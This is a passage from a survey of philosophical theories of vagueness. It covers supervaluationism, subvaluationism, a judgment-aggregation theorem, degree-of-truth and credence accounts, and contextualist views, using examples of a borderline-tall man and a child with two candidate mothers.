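Almost everyone accepts that "he is tall" is true if and only if he is tall. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this principle conflicts with treating truth as supertruth. Together with excluded middle, the principle implies that either "he is tall" or "he is not tall" is true of the man of 180 cm, but in the table neither is supertrue.

Fine responds by distinguishing two notions of truth. One satisfies the principle and is exactly as vague as the statement in question, so if a man is borderline tall, it is borderline whether "he is tall" is true in this sense. The other is the ordinary notion, which Fine defines as being definitely true in the vaguer sense, and it does not satisfy the principle. Fine treats the vaguer notion as more basic, which is a large concession because everyone can then agree that "he is tall" is true or false in the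 basic sense. The dispute with epistemicists is then about what "definitely" means, as Domosławski says of the supervaluationists who accept bivalence.

In 2020 Fine also gave up the idea that a single case can be borderline by itself, and argued that vagueness is a feature of a whole range of cases. On this view, we must suspend judgement somewhere in a line of men, but there is no particular man about whom we must do so. Fine still thinks that nobody can deny an instance of excluded middle. But he rejects the long conjunction "the first man is tall or not, and the second man is tall or not, and so on", because it implies a sharp cut-off. Williamson objects that the resulting logic invalidates even more harmless inferences than intuitionistic logic does. The theory also seems to fit the case of the two mothers badly, since that case does not belong to a range of gradually changing cases.

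### Subvaluationism

Subvaluationists replace "every" in Fine's definition with "some". A statement is true if it is true on at least one admissible precisification, and false if it is false on at least one. "The man of 180 cm is tall" and "the man of 180 cm is not tall" are then both true. A subvaluationist can accept both statements but reject their conjunction, because the conjunction is false on every precisification.

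She must also give up the rule that from "A" and "if A then B" one may infer "B". A man of 170 cm, for example, is not tall on any cut-off. "If the 180 cm man is tall, so is the 170 cm man" is true on the 181 cut-off, because its first half is false there. "The 180 cm man is tall" is true on the 179 cut-off. But "the 170 cm man is tall" is not true on any cut-off. Giving up the rule blocks the sorites paradox, but most people would regard the rule as more secure than the theory.

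Fine suspects that the choice between the two theories is only verbal, because what he calls true is what a subvaluationist would call true and not false. He prefers his own notion of truth because it is more closely connected with assertion and inference.

### Precisifications as voters

List, Egré and Dietrich (2026), in *Supervaluationism about vagueness and indeterminacy*, ask which rules could determine overall truth from truth on each precisification. They use judgment aggregation, the theory of how a group such as a court can combine its members' yes-or-no judgments. They treat each precisification as a voter who gives a complete and consistent set of classical verdicts.

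Majority voting is an obvious rule, but the three men above already defeat it. Two of the three cut-offs make the 182 cm man tall, and two make the 180 cm man not tall. But only one cut-off makes both statements true, so a majority accepts each statement and rejects their conjunction. The theorem imposes five conditions on an acceptable rule:

1. *Unrestricted domain*: the rule gives a result for every possible combination of classical verdicts.
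2. *Consequence-closed truth*: whatever follows logically from overall truths is an overall truth.
3. *Global unanimity preservation*: if all the precisifications agree about every sentence, their shared verdicts are the overall ones.
4. *Sentence-wise independence*: whether a sentence is true overall depends only on which precisifications make it true, and not on their verdicts about other sentences.
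5. *Sensitivity*: each precisification can make a difference to the result in at least one possible situation.

Supervaluationism is the only rule that satisfies all five conditions. Call a set of precisifications decisive if a sentence true on exactly those precisifications is true overall. The conditions imply that the same sets are decisive for every sentence. Take two decisive sets, and let P be true on exactly the first and Q on exactly the second. P and Q are both true overall, so by condition 2 "P and Q" is too. But "P and Q" is true only where the sets overlap, so the overlap is also decisive. If there are finitely many precisifications, repeating this step leads to a smallest decisive set, which condition 3 prevents from being empty. A precisification outside that set would never affect whether a sentence is true overall, contrary to condition 5. So the smallest decisive set contains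 every precisification, and a sentence is true overall only if it is true on all of them.

Replacing condition 2 alone with *rejection-closed truth* yields subvaluationism. Under the new condition, if denying every sentence that is not true would commit us to denying P, then P is not true either. "A or B" is therefore true only if A is true or B is true, as Tappenden's critic wanted. But the critic would probably dislike the result, since a subvaluationist has to say of each of the three men that he is the last tall man.

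List and colleagues prove that if every sentence must be true or false and never both, no rule meets the other conditions. If we give up sensitivity, the only rules left are those that always follow one precisification. Social choice theorists call such rules dictatorships, and the same mathematics yields Kenneth Arrow's theorem about combining people's preferences. List and colleagues link dictatorship to epistemicism, the view that one of the candidate lines is correct although we do not know which. The theorem does not identify the correct line either.

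This answers the suspicion that Fine chose his rule arbitrarily, but it need not persuade opponents of supervaluationism, since each can reject one of the conditions. Sensitivity amounts to the assumption that every admissible precisification matters to the truth, which an epistemicist denies. She may also deny that overall truth depends on a collection of candidate lines, since Williamson holds that a word's use determines where the line falls. Someone who thinks that "tall or not tall" cannot be true when neither half is true will reject independence.

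The unrestricted domain condition is also doubtful for vague words. Taken literally, it allows a voter who counts a man of 180 cm as tall and a man of 182 cm as not tall, which penumbral connections forbid. One could build these connections into the notion of consistency, and List and colleagues also prove a version of the theorem for a single fixed set of verdicts, with somewhat different conditions. Another option is to take a majority vote only on simple sentences such as "the 182 cm man is tall", and to derive everything else by logic. If the cut-offs differ only in their position on a single scale, the majority verdicts match those of the middle cut-off, here 181 cm. This rule violates independence, but it gives a sharp boundary without choosing a dictator in advance.

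The link with epistemicism also depends on there being finitely many precisifications. Height varies continuously, so there may be infinitely many places to draw the line for "tall". With infinitely many precisifications, the results that single out supervaluationism and subvaluationism still hold, but the dictatorship result fails. Other rules then also make every sentence true or false, although nobody can explicitly construct one. List and colleagues leave open how these rules relate to Williamson's view.

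### What a supervaluationist says about the two mothers

If 180 cm is between the lowest and highest admissible lines for "tall", then the statement that the man is tall has no correct answer, and nor does the statement that he is not. It is nevertheless true that he is one or the other. (Whether we should act only on what is supertrue is a further question.)

For the two mothers, the admissible precisifications presumably include "the woman who gave birth" and "the woman whose egg grew into the child". If they all keep the principle that a child has exactly one mother, then it is supertrue that the child has a mother, but not supertrue of either woman that she is the mother. This seems better than Williamson's default, which might leave the child with no mother. But perhaps the principle was only a fact about how children used to come into the world. In that case "a woman who gave birth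 to the child or supplied the egg" may also be admissible, and on that precisification the child has two mothers.

Fine recognizes that such cases differ from the man's. He distinguishes words that have borderline cases from words that merely could have them, which he says is roughly Waismann's distinction between vagueness and open texture. He also says that old truths should constrain new decisions because we want to settle a new case without overturning what we have already recorded as true. So an admissible precisification of "mother" must classify every earlier clear case correctly and preserve the penumbral connections.

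Requiring an admissible rule to classify every earlier case correctly and give each child one mother excludes very little. Consider the rule that a child's mother is the woman who gave birth, unless another woman supplied the egg, in which case the mother is the midwife. This rule meets both requirements. If it were admissible, then when one woman supplies the egg and another gives birth, it would not even be true that one of the two is the mother. The scale of height rules out such odd rules for "tall", because the line has to fall somewhere on it, but "mother" has no scale.

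For theories on which we make a word precise by replacing it, Varzi describes a further requirement that any two speakers be able, in principle, to adopt the replacement and to know that both have done so. The midwife rule would pass this test too, since people could adopt it. Fine officially takes admissibility as primitive, so he does not have to say what excludes the midwife rule. Anyone who wants the theory to give verdicts on new cases does have to say, and clear cases and penumbral connections alone are not enough to exclude it. They need some reason to think that "the woman who gave birth" continues the old use of "mother" and the midwife rule does not.

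## Degrees of truth and degrees of belief

Supervaluationists say that "he is tall" is neither true nor false of both the 182 cm man and the 180 cm man, although the first seems closer to being tall. Numbers between 0 and 1 can mark the difference, but assigning 0.5 to "he is tall" can mean two things. The number can be a degree of truth, so that the statement is half true, or a credence (a degree of belief), which measures how confident somebody is. An epistemicist thinks that "he is tall" is wholly true or wholly false, but she can still have a credence of 0.5 in it, as she can in the claim that a tossed coin has landed heads.

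### The rules, and a sorites with numbers

Degree theorists usually work out the degrees of complex statements from the degrees of their parts:

- "Not P" has a degree of one minus the degree of P.
- "P and Q" has the lower of the two degrees.
- "P or Q" has the higher of the two degrees.

Degree theorists disagree about how to treat "if". On a popular rule from the Polish logician Jan Łukasiewicz, "if P then Q" is wholly true when Q is at least as true as P. Otherwise, its degree of truth is 1 minus the difference between P's degree and Q's.

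Suppose that a man of 1,900 mm or more is tall to degree 1, a man of 1,700 mm or less is tall to degree 0, and the degree falls by 0.005 with each millimetre in between. The 180 cm man is then tall to degree 0.5. Each step of the sorites between 1,900 and 1,700 mm, such as "if a man of 1,800 mm is tall, so is a man of 1,799 mm", is true to degree 0.995. The general step premise is as true as its least true instance, so it also has degree 0.995. Each step can lose up to 0.005 of truth, so two hundred steps can lead from degree 1 to degree 0. This would explain why we find the premise so convincing although it leads to a falsehood.

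The explanation depends on Łukasiewicz's rule. If we read "if P then Q" as "not P or Q", the step from 1,800 to 1,799 mm is only half true (the higher of 0.5 and 0.495), and it is harder to see why anybody believes the general premise.

Credences give a similar explanation without degrees of truth. Suppose an epistemicist is certain that the cutoff lies between 1,700 and 1,900 mm and thinks each of the two hundred possible places equally likely. Her credence in each step in that range is 0.995, but she is certain that one of the steps fails, so her credence in the general premise is 0. She is like the author in the preface paradox, who is confident of every sentence in her long book and also confident that it contains a mistake. Keefe (2021), in *Prefaces, Sorites and Guides to Reasoning*, asks whether this likeness supports a solution to the sorites in terms of degrees. At most, the likeness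 seems to explain why each step is attractive. People new to the paradox also accept the general premise, which has a high degree of truth but, for the epistemicist, a credence of 0.

### Smith's case for degrees of truth

Nicholas J. J. Smith defends degrees of truth in *Vagueness and Degrees of Truth* (2008). His argument starts from a definition of vagueness, which Williams (2011) sets out in *Nicholas JJ Smith*, a discussion of the book. On this definition, "tall" is vague because, whenever two men are very similar in the respects that matter for being tall, "he is tall" is very similar in respect of truth for both of them. If there are only two truth values, then somewhere in a line of men ordered by height, a millimetre takes us from a wholly true statement to a wholly false one, so "tall" would not be vague. A third value doesn't help much, because the step from true to "neither" is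 still large. Fermüller (2010), in a review also titled *Vagueness and Degrees of Truth*, remarks that once we accept more than two values, it seems natural to go beyond three.

An epistemicist can reject the definition. She can agree that we should be about equally confident that two men of very similar height are tall, but deny that the statements about them must be about equally true. Most people already feel that a millimetre cannot make a great difference to how true such a statement is, and Smith's argument will persuade them, but it gives an epistemicist no reason to feel the same.

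Earlier degree theories had trouble with logic, because "tall or not tall" is only half true of the 180 cm man. Smith keeps the classical arguments by redefining validity. An argument is valid if, whenever all its premises are more than half true, its conclusion is at least half true. If "if P then Q" means "not P or Q", this definition counts exactly the classically valid arguments as valid. The sorites is then valid, but some of its steps are not more than half true, so we don't have to accept the conclusion. The general premise looked less convincing on this reading of "if", so Smith has to explain its appeal another way, for example by our habit of ignoring tiny differences.

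### Is "tall and not tall" half true?

The rule for "and" makes "he is tall and not tall" true to degree 0.5 of the 180 cm man. Many critics think this refutes the idea of degrees of truth. Stephen Schiffer raises two other objections in *The Things We Mean* (2003), and MacFarlane answers both in *The Things We (Sorta Kinda) Believe* (2006).

Schiffer says that a degree theorist must count only statements with degree 1, or something near it, as true. It would then be definitely wrong to say "it is true that Harry is bald" when Harry is a borderline case, yet we are tempted both to say this and to deny it. MacFarlane replies that "it is true that Harry is bald" should have the same degree of truth as "Harry is bald". If that degree is 0.5, calling the statement true is as correct as calling it false, which fits our temptation to do both.

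Schiffer also objects that reductio can take us from wholly true premises to an almost wholly false conclusion. MacFarlane regards this as a merit. Anyone who accepts the undisputed facts in the line-drawing version of the sorites but rejects the sharp boundary has to give up one of the classical rules. Degrees of truth explain what is wrong with reductio here, since deriving a contradiction from S shows only that S is not wholly true, not that it is wholly false.

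These replies do not help with an example that MacFarlane adapts from Keefe. Tek is taller than Tim, and both are borderline tall, Tek to degree 0.5 and Tim to degree 0.4. "Tek is not tall" also has degree 0.5. So "Tim is tall and Tek is not" has degree 0.4, the same as "Tim and Tek are both tall". But Tim is shorter than Tek, so the first statement ought to be plainly false. Fine's blob on the border of pink and red raised the same difficulty.

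Ordinary probabilities give the right answers. Any cutoff that makes Tim tall makes Tek tall too, so the probability that Tim is tall and Tek is not is 0. The probability that both are tall is therefore the probability that Tim is, 0.4. The minimum rule happens to be correct for "both are tall" because the two men are compared on the same scale. Lawry, an engineering mathematician, found that the minimum and maximum rules follow from probabilities in this way in general if each statement is true, false or borderline in a three-valued logic, but only for part of the language on the classical and supervaluationist accounts.

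### Credence as expected degree of truth

A degree theorist still needs an account of belief, because we often don't know a man's height, as well as being unsure how to classify it. Smith proposes that your credence in a statement should be its expected degree of truth, which is the average of the degrees it might have, weighted by how probable you think each one is.

For example, suppose that you are about to meet a friend's son. You think there is a probability of 0.3 that he is 190 cm, 0.5 that he is 180 cm and 0.2 that he is 170 cm. With the degrees above, your credence that he is tall should be

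0.3 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.55.

If you knew that he was not 180 cm, you would be averaging only 1s and 0s, so the result would be an ordinary probability. If you knew that he was 180 cm, your credence would equal the degree of truth, 0.5.

Smith wants a single number for a credence because he identifies it with the strength of a tendency to act, and he thinks nobody can have two such strengths at once. For example, a person cannot back slowly away from a dog and run away screaming at the same time.

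The formula leaves little room for differences between people. Suppose you and I both know that a man is 180 cm, and I am more willing than you are to call such men tall. Smith's formula gives us the same credence that he is tall, because there is only one possible height to average over and the degree of truth at that height does not depend on us. Smith could say that one of us is mistaken about the degree, and that the formula describes what an ideal thinker would believe. But then it is less informative about the beliefs people actually have.

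The average can also be the same in cases that call for different behavior. Suppose a man behind a curtain is equally likely to be 190 cm or 170 cm tall. Your credence that he is tall is 0.5, the same as for the 180 cm man in front of you. Drawing the curtain would settle whether the first man is tall, but nothing you could do would settle whether the second man is. Smith himself says that you should not make ordinary bets on borderline cases, so a credence of 0.5 does not by itself determine how you should behave.

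### Schiffer's two kinds of partial belief

Schiffer distinguishes the two states of mind. *Standard partial belief*, our attitude to the man behind the curtain, obeys the laws of probability. *Vagueness-related partial belief*, the ambivalence we feel about the man in front of us, follows the minimum and maximum rules, although Schiffer does not think that truth itself comes in degrees. He uses this second attitude to explain borderline cases. Roughly, a statement is borderline if somebody in an ideal position to judge could rationally have a vagueness-related partial belief in it. Wright (2006), in *Vagueness-related Partial Belief and the Constitution of Borderline Cases*, finds this attempt of great interest because philosophers have seldom tried to say explicitly what being a borderline case consists in.

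Suppose Donald is borderline old and borderline bald. You know his age and have inspected his scalp, and you half believe each statement. If your half-beliefs are probabilities, and the two statements are independent, your credence that he is old and bald should be 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. On Schiffer's view it should be 0.5. MacFarlane, who uses a borderline shiny coin and a borderline old one, thinks 0.5 is perfectly rational. He points out that an epistemicist has to give a very low credence to a long conjunction of independent borderline statements. With ten statements at 0.5 each, the credence would be less than one in a thousand.

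An epistemicist can accept this. If there are ten hidden facts, it would be a remarkable coincidence for them all to turn out the same way. The answer 0.5 may seem natural because we hear the question as "how far does Donald fit this description?" rather than "how likely is it to be true?" But if we hear it that way, we have an attitude to Donald that is not uncertainty about a hidden fact, and Schiffer can be right about that attitude even if the epistemicist is right about truth.

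The claim that Donald has an even number of hairs is not vague, and your credence in it is 0.5 because you have not counted. Ordinary probability gives 0.125 to "Donald is old and bald and has an even number of hairs". Smith's formula gives 0.25, because the statement is half true if the number is even and false if it is odd. Schiffer needs rules for statements that involve both kinds of belief. For two independent statements, he multiplies the standard beliefs and takes the lower of the vague ones. You have no standard belief that Donald is old and bald, and no vague belief that the number of his hairs is even. Both results are therefore 0 under these rules, so you would have no belief of either kind in the whole statement, although you half believe each part.

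Schiffer could reply that he worked out these rules only for statements in which somebody has some belief of both kinds. MacFarlane shows that they fail there too. According to Schiffer's basic law, your vague and standard beliefs in a statement and in its negation, four numbers in all, must add up to 1. MacFarlane imagines John, who is unsure how many hairs Frank has and how tall Mary is, where some of the possibilities are borderline and others are clear. John's beliefs are:

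| | Vague, for | Vague, against | Standard, for | Standard, against | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frank is bald | 0.39 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 1 |
| Mary is tall | 0.26 | 0.14 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 1 |
| Frank is bald and Mary is tall | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.06 | 0.44 | 0.97 |

The last row follows from Schiffer's rules but breaks his law. Smith's average cannot have this problem, because the degrees of truth of a statement and its negation always add up to 1. Here it gives about 0.37 to "Frank is bald and Mary is tall" and 0.63 to its negation. MacFarlane nevertheless finds the idea of two dimensions of belief compelling and hopes somebody will work out consistent rules for it.

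### Field: low credence in both

Hartry Field drops an assumption that the epistemicist and Smith share, that your credences in a statement and its negation must add up to 1. In *Indeterminacy, Degree of Belief, and Excluded Middle*, Field (2000) compares a question about a detail deep inside a black hole with the question of whether Joe, who is borderline rich, is rich. Nobody can answer either question, but Field thinks that there is a fact about the black hole and that it makes sense to wonder what it is. He finds it "beyond belief" that the question about Joe is anything like that. He thinks that someone who considers it misguided even to speculate about whether Joe is rich should have a low credence that Joe is rich and a low credence that he is not.

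Field uses the "definitely" operator to calculate credences. Your credence in P is the probability that definitely P. In the example of the friend's son, suppose that men of 190 cm are definitely tall, those of 170 cm are definitely not, and those of 180 cm are borderline. Your credence that he is tall is 0.3 and that he is not tall is 0.2. The missing 0.5 measures how far you regard the question as having no answer. Your credence that he is tall or not tall is still 1, because that is definitely true whatever his height, so Field can keep classical logic while giving up classical probability. If you are certain that a question isn't borderline, your credences obey the ordinary laws. Field counts this as an advantage over Schiffer, whose two kinds of belief follow separate laws, neither of which is a special case of the other.

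Field also hopes to explain what "definitely" means. Supervaluationists explain it as truth on all admissible precisifications, but he thinks we must already understand "definitely" to say which precisifications are admissible. He compares it to objective chance. Nobody has defined chance in other terms, yet we understand it because we know how an opinion about the chance of heads should affect our confidence in heads. Similarly, on his view, to regard a statement as borderline is to have credences in it and its negation that add up to less than 1. This explains what it is to treat a case as borderline, but Field leaves open whether there is any further fact for us to be right about.

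One drawback is that Field's numbers no longer reflect how close someone is to being tall, which is what made them attractive. If you are certain that men of 182 cm and 180 cm are both borderline, your credence that the first is tall is 0, and so is your credence that the second is, even though the first is closer to being tall. You also have credence 0 that a man of 150 cm is tall. Your credences about him differ only in that you have credence 1 that he is *not* tall, compared with 0 for each of the other two.

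### The betting argument

The usual argument that credences must add up to 1 relies on Bruno de Finetti's definition of credence by betting. In *Vagueness and Imprecise Credence*, Mahtani illustrates the definition with a bet that pays £10 if a fair coin lands heads. You name a price for the bet, as a fraction of the prize, and a bookie then decides whether you buy it or sell it. If you say 0.8, he makes you buy the bet for £8. If you say 0.2, he makes you sell it for £2, and you owe him £10 if the coin lands heads. You avoid a bad deal only by naming your real credence, 0.5.

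Now suppose you follow Field and name 0.3 for "the son is tall" and 0.2 for "the son is not tall". The bookie buys the first bet from you for £3 and the second for £2. You now have £5, and you owe £10 if he is tall and £10 if he is not. Field accepts that the son is one or the other, so you seem bound to lose £5.

Whether you lose depends on what happens to the bets if the son turns out to be 180 cm. If a bet pays only when its statement is definitely true, you keep the £5 in that case and lose £5 in the others. The gain and the loss each have a probability of 0.5, so Field's prices are fair. If a borderline result cancels the bets and everyone gets their money back, the fair prices are 0.6 and 0.4, which add up to 1, but only because they ignore the borderline case. If a referee has to decide, you are betting on the referee's ruling, and Field has no objection to ordinary probabilities for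 that.

The betting argument works against Field only if one of the bets always wins, even when nobody can tell which. An epistemicist believes this. Field cannot easily deny it, since he accepts excluded middle, but he can say that there is no fact about which bet has won, so nobody could ever collect. This is no stranger than the supervaluationist's claim that some man is the last tall one, though it is not true of any particular man that he is. Field rejects the assumption that classical logic requires classical probability. The betting argument does not seem to establish that assumption, since it works for coins only because we can look at them to see which bet has won.

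Smith also has to change the bets. He imagines bets whose winnings depend on the degree of truth, so that a £10 bet on the 180 cm man being tall pays £5. With such bets, somebody who follows his formula avoids a sure loss. But no real bookie could settle them, because people would argue about whether the statement was true to degree 0.5 or 0.6.

### One sharp line or many

Another objection is that degrees of truth replace one unbelievable boundary with many. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that adding any finite number of values between true and false doesn't solve the problem, because there will be a line wherever one value gives way to the next. Infinitely many values remove the large jumps, but there is still a shortest man who is tall to degree 1. In the example above he is 1,900 mm tall, and nothing in our use of "tall" seems to favour that number over 1,899. There is also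 a shortest man who is tall to at least degree 0.9, another for 0.8, and so on.

MacFarlane adds that degrees make communication harder to explain. He thinks that when I call an apple large, I must intend you to recognise what I am asserting. It would already be difficult for us to coordinate on an exact cutoff, and harder to coordinate on a degree for every possible size, since there are many more ways of assigning degrees than there are cutoffs.

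A degree theorist can reply that the exact numbers are a feature of her model, like the sharp outline of a country on a map, and that only their order and rough size matter. This reply protects her solution to the sorites, which needs only small drops in degree. It works less well for Smith's formula, whose result depends on the numbers being averaged. She can also accept that there are exact degrees we do not know. *Fuzzy Epistemicism* (MacFarlane 2010) argues for a hybrid of this sort, in which borderline statements have intermediate degrees of truth and we are also ignorant about them. An unknown line between degree 1 and degree 0.995 is easier to believe in than an unknown line between true and false, because so little changes across it.

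Credences have a similar problem. Mahtani asks how confident you are that her neighbour has a tin of sardines in the kitchen cupboard. You might say 0.352, but you could just as easily have said 0.353. She suggests that "credence" is vague and that we should treat it as supervaluationists treat "tall". In *Belief, certainty and vagueness* (2026), Keefe likewise argues that our talk of belief is vague and that some states of mind are borderline beliefs.

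### The man of 180 cm and the two mothers

For somebody who knows that the man is 180 cm and gives his being tall a middling number, the views assign these values:

| | He is tall | He is not tall | Tall and not tall | Tall or not tall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Degree of truth | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Epistemicist's credence | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Smith's credence | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Schiffer's vague belief | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
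| Field's credence | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Degrees of truth are much less natural for the two mothers. Patrick Grim, in *A Fuzzy Fairly Happy Face*, offers his fuzzy account only for continuous phenomena or matters of degree, such as baldness and height. If we said that it is half true of each woman that she is the mother, then by the rule for "or" it would be only half true that either of them is, which is worse than what the supervaluationist could say. Smith's definition of vagueness doesn't help to fix the numbers either, because no series of very similar cases links the two women.

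Perhaps a case can belong to a category to some degree without lying on a single scale. The psychologist James Hampton (2007) defends a theory on which people classify things by their similarity to a typical example, and he applies graded membership to nouns like "chair" and "vegetable". Each of the two women has some of the features of a typical mother. But to give each a numerical degree, we would have to decide how much giving birth counts compared with supplying the egg, which is nearly the question we started with.

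Credences do not need a scale. An epistemicist can divide her confidence among the four possible answers: one woman, the other, both or neither. Field can also handle the case, and he discusses a similar one. Before Newton, people used "heavier than" almost entirely for things on the surface of the earth, where mass and weight go together. Suppose an object on the moon has more mass but less weight than an object on earth. Field thinks there is no fact about whether the moon object is heavier in the old sense, since past use favoured mass and weight about equally. If the moon object had both more mass and more weight, it would definitely be heavier in that sense.

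He adds that our own words may contain such indeterminacy without our knowing it, so we may be unsure whether a question has an answer. His account of credence can express this uncertainty. Somebody who suspects that past use of "mother" favours the woman who gave birth, but doubts that it settles the matter, might have a credence of 0.3 that this woman is the mother and 0.1 that she is not. If an argument from past use then convinced this person that there is a correct answer, the two credences would rise until they added up to 1.

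## Contextualist and permissive views: competent speakers may go either way

Epistemicists, supervaluationists and degree theorists all ask what status "he is tall" already has before anybody says it of the 180 cm man. Other philosophers think the speaker helps decide that status. On their view, a speaker who knows his height and knows English may call him tall or decline to without misusing the word. In *Shifting Sands*, Graff (2000, later published as Delia Graff Fara) describes a casting agent who is looking for somebody to play Yul Brynner, who had no hair, and turns an actor away because he is not bald. The next day she is casting the part of Mikhail Gorbachev, who had a little hair, and tells the same actor that at least he is bald. Both remarks seem fine, although she is comparing him with different men each time.

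This freedom has limits. Speakers may not call a 150 cm man tall or count any man as both tall and short, and if they call one man tall, they must say the same of every taller man. Supervaluationists put the same limits on admissible precisifications, the permitted ways of drawing the line. But they count a statement as true only if it is true on all of them, while permissive views let a speaker choose one.

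### Graff: a boundary that moves when we look for it

Graff adds that when the similarity between two things is salient, meaning that people are actively attending to it, a vague word must apply to both or to neither. Suppose you are discreetly describing two suspicious men in an airport, and your friend asks whether they are tall. Both are a little over five foot eleven, so you may say yes or no. But one is only just noticeably shorter than the other, so you may not say that one is tall and the other is not. When nobody is attending to the similarity, the boundary can fall between the two things. For example, a teacher who splits her class by height into two basketball teams can truly say that the tall pupils are in the first team, even if the last child in it is barely taller than the first child in the other.

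This explains why people believe the step premise of the sorites. To check whether a man is tall if his slightly taller neighbour is, you have to think about the two together. That makes their similarity salient, so the conditional is true while you are checking it. The general premise is still false, because there is a boundary elsewhere in the line. Graff says the boundary "can never be where we are looking". Fine had suggested that the premise attracts us partly because any exact cutoff would seem arbitrary. Graff answers that if I keep tugging your ear, it is arbitrary which tug makes you angry, but nobody infers that you will never get angry.

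On her account, attention can move the boundary because "tall" means "having significantly more height than is typical", and which differences are significant depends on our interests. If you spill a few grains while making coffee, you don't count and replace them, because the trouble would outweigh the benefit. The two amounts are the same for your purposes. Two men whose heights differ by a millimetre are also the same for our purposes when we are considering both, so one has significantly more height than is typical only if the other does. The argument does not apply to pairs that nobody is considering, because they cause us no trouble.

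If every neighbouring pair in the line were salient at once, the boundary could not fall anywhere. Graff replies that nobody can attend to so many pairs together, and that heights must be worth distinguishing somewhere if any height is to count as significant. She accepts bivalence and takes it as a brute fact that on each occasion there is a least height that counts as tall. Her view is therefore close to epistemicism, except that the boundary moves. People who doubt that there is one exact boundary are unlikely to find it easier to accept a new one for each occasion.

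MacFarlane, in *Vagueness as Indecision*, objects to her definition. If "large apple" meant "significantly larger than is typical", we could fairly ask a speaker whether she was comparing it with the average apple, the expected apple or a healthy apple, and to whom the difference was significant. But the speaker may have had no answer in mind, and her hearers could not have guessed one.

### Shapiro: the forced march and the jump

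A philosopher can answer a sorites argument by rejecting a premise, but that does not help in the *forced march*, in which people must give a verdict on each case in turn. Suppose a group walks along a line of 501 men, from 2000 mm down to 1500 mm, each 1 mm shorter than the last, and must agree on "tall" or "not tall" for each man before moving to the next. They start with "tall", and unless they are willing to apply it even to the 1500 mm man, they have to switch somewhere. When they do, they give opposite verdicts on two men whom they cannot tell apart by eye. Allowing "unclear" as a third answer does not help, since there will still be a first man they call "unclear".

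In *Vagueness in Context* (2006), Stewart Shapiro holds that a verdict on a borderline case is true because competent speakers judge it so, provided that their audience goes along. He connects this freedom to go either way with Waismann's open texture. Once speakers accept a verdict, it goes on the conversational record, the running list of what they take for granted, and it binds them until they withdraw it. Shapiro also keeps a principle of tolerance, but as a limit on what people may hold at one time. They may not judge one man tall while judging a man who is only marginally shorter not tall.

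Suppose the group calls everyone tall down to 1,791 mm, and then calls the man of 1,790 mm not tall. Tolerance now prevents them from holding that the man of 1,791 mm is tall, so that verdict comes off the record, along with the verdicts on 1,792 mm, 1,793 mm and others some way back up the line. If they now return to the man of 1,795 mm, they may well say that he is not tall. The record never contains "tall" for one man and "not tall" for his neighbour. The earlier verdicts were true while they were on the record, so they were not mistakes.

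Nothing special about the man of 1,790 mm explains the jump. Shapiro doesn't need such an explanation, since the group could have jumped anywhere in the borderline region. It is less clear how many verdicts they then withdraw. They certainly keep their verdict on the man of two metres, but an exact number of withdrawals would set another sharp boundary.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Mark Sainsbury advises defenders of the paradox to present the cases in random order. The group might then call the man of 1,791 mm "tall" and, an hour and many men later, call the man of 1,790 mm "not tall" without anybody noticing. It seems Shapiro would have to say that they broke a rule. Graff would not, since on her view only the similarities that people notice constrain them. But both theories rely on what happens in the minds of people going through the cases, and Sorensen objects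 that a sorites argument can exist without anybody going through it. His example repeats "mother of" a thousand times, which makes a phrase too long for anyone to think with.

### Raffman: several permitted ways of using a word

For Graff and Shapiro, the word's application changes because our interests or the conversational record have changed. Diana Raffman, in *Unruly Words* (2014), holds that even when neither changes, a vague word has several permissible ranges of application. A speaker going down the line has to stop calling the men tall somewhere, but several stopping places are equally good and the choice among them is arbitrary. The 180 cm man is tall relative to some of these ranges and not relative to others. A speaker who stops at 1,790 mm today and at 1,805 mm tomorrow makes no mistake on either day, and the word keeps its meaning.

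Raffman explains the jump psychologically. The speaker's way of seeing the series flips, much as an ambiguous drawing can suddenly look different, and she then stays with the new category as long as she can. So if she goes back up the line, she will say "not tall" of some men she called tall on the way down. Raffman and two psychologists confirmed this pattern in an experiment. She also thinks that nobody has to treat any case as borderline, since a minority of fluent speakers draw a sharp line between yellow and orange. An opponent can answer that some words seem to require borderline cases, since a pupil who thinks "noonish" means "within ten minutes of noon" has not yet learned what "-ish" means.

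### Wright: conflicting verdicts without fault

Wright also allows competent speakers to go either way, but he denies that their verdicts determine what is true. He counts a case as definite if, whenever two people give conflicting verdicts on it, at least one of them must have some cognitive shortcoming, such as bad eyesight or a poor grasp of the word. In a borderline case, two people can disagree without either having such a shortcoming.

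The claim that neither person is wrong is too strong. If the man is tall, whoever denied it said something false, and if he is not tall, the other person did. So if neither said anything false, he is neither tall nor not tall, which is the contradiction Williamson derives from denying bivalence. Wright needs the weaker claim that neither person made a mistake in how they reached their verdict. An epistemicist can accept that too, since two competent people can guess and one of them can guess wrong.

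The epistemicist and Wright therefore disagree about bivalence. She asserts that one of the two speakers is right, while Wright neither asserts nor denies this. He compares her hidden boundaries to the hidden realm of numbers that, according to some philosophers of mathematics, guarantees that every mathematical statement is true or false even if nobody could ever prove which. Intuitionists don't claim such a guarantee, and Wright doesn't claim one for "tall". He thinks that asserting bivalence would require a reason to believe that facts about who is tall can lie beyond anything speakers could recognise, and that we have no such reason. In 2021 Wright also concluded that there are no *definite* borderline cases, so, as on Raffman's view, nobody is ever bound to call a case borderline.

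### MacFarlane: undecided, not uncertain

MacFarlane suggests that when we know a man's height but hesitate to call him tall, we are undecided about what to count as tall, not uncertain about anything. He asks us to imagine starting work in an apple-sorting plant, where a supervisor points at passing apples and says "that's a large one" or "that's a medium one". The conveyor belt has a millimetre grid, so we already know the size of every apple. We learn how to use "large" here, and by agreeing with the supervisor we adopt a plan for using it. This is a kind of expressivism, the view that some statements express plans or attitudes rather than describe facts. MacFarlane models it on Allan Gibbard's view that "I ought to pack now" expresses a plan to pack.

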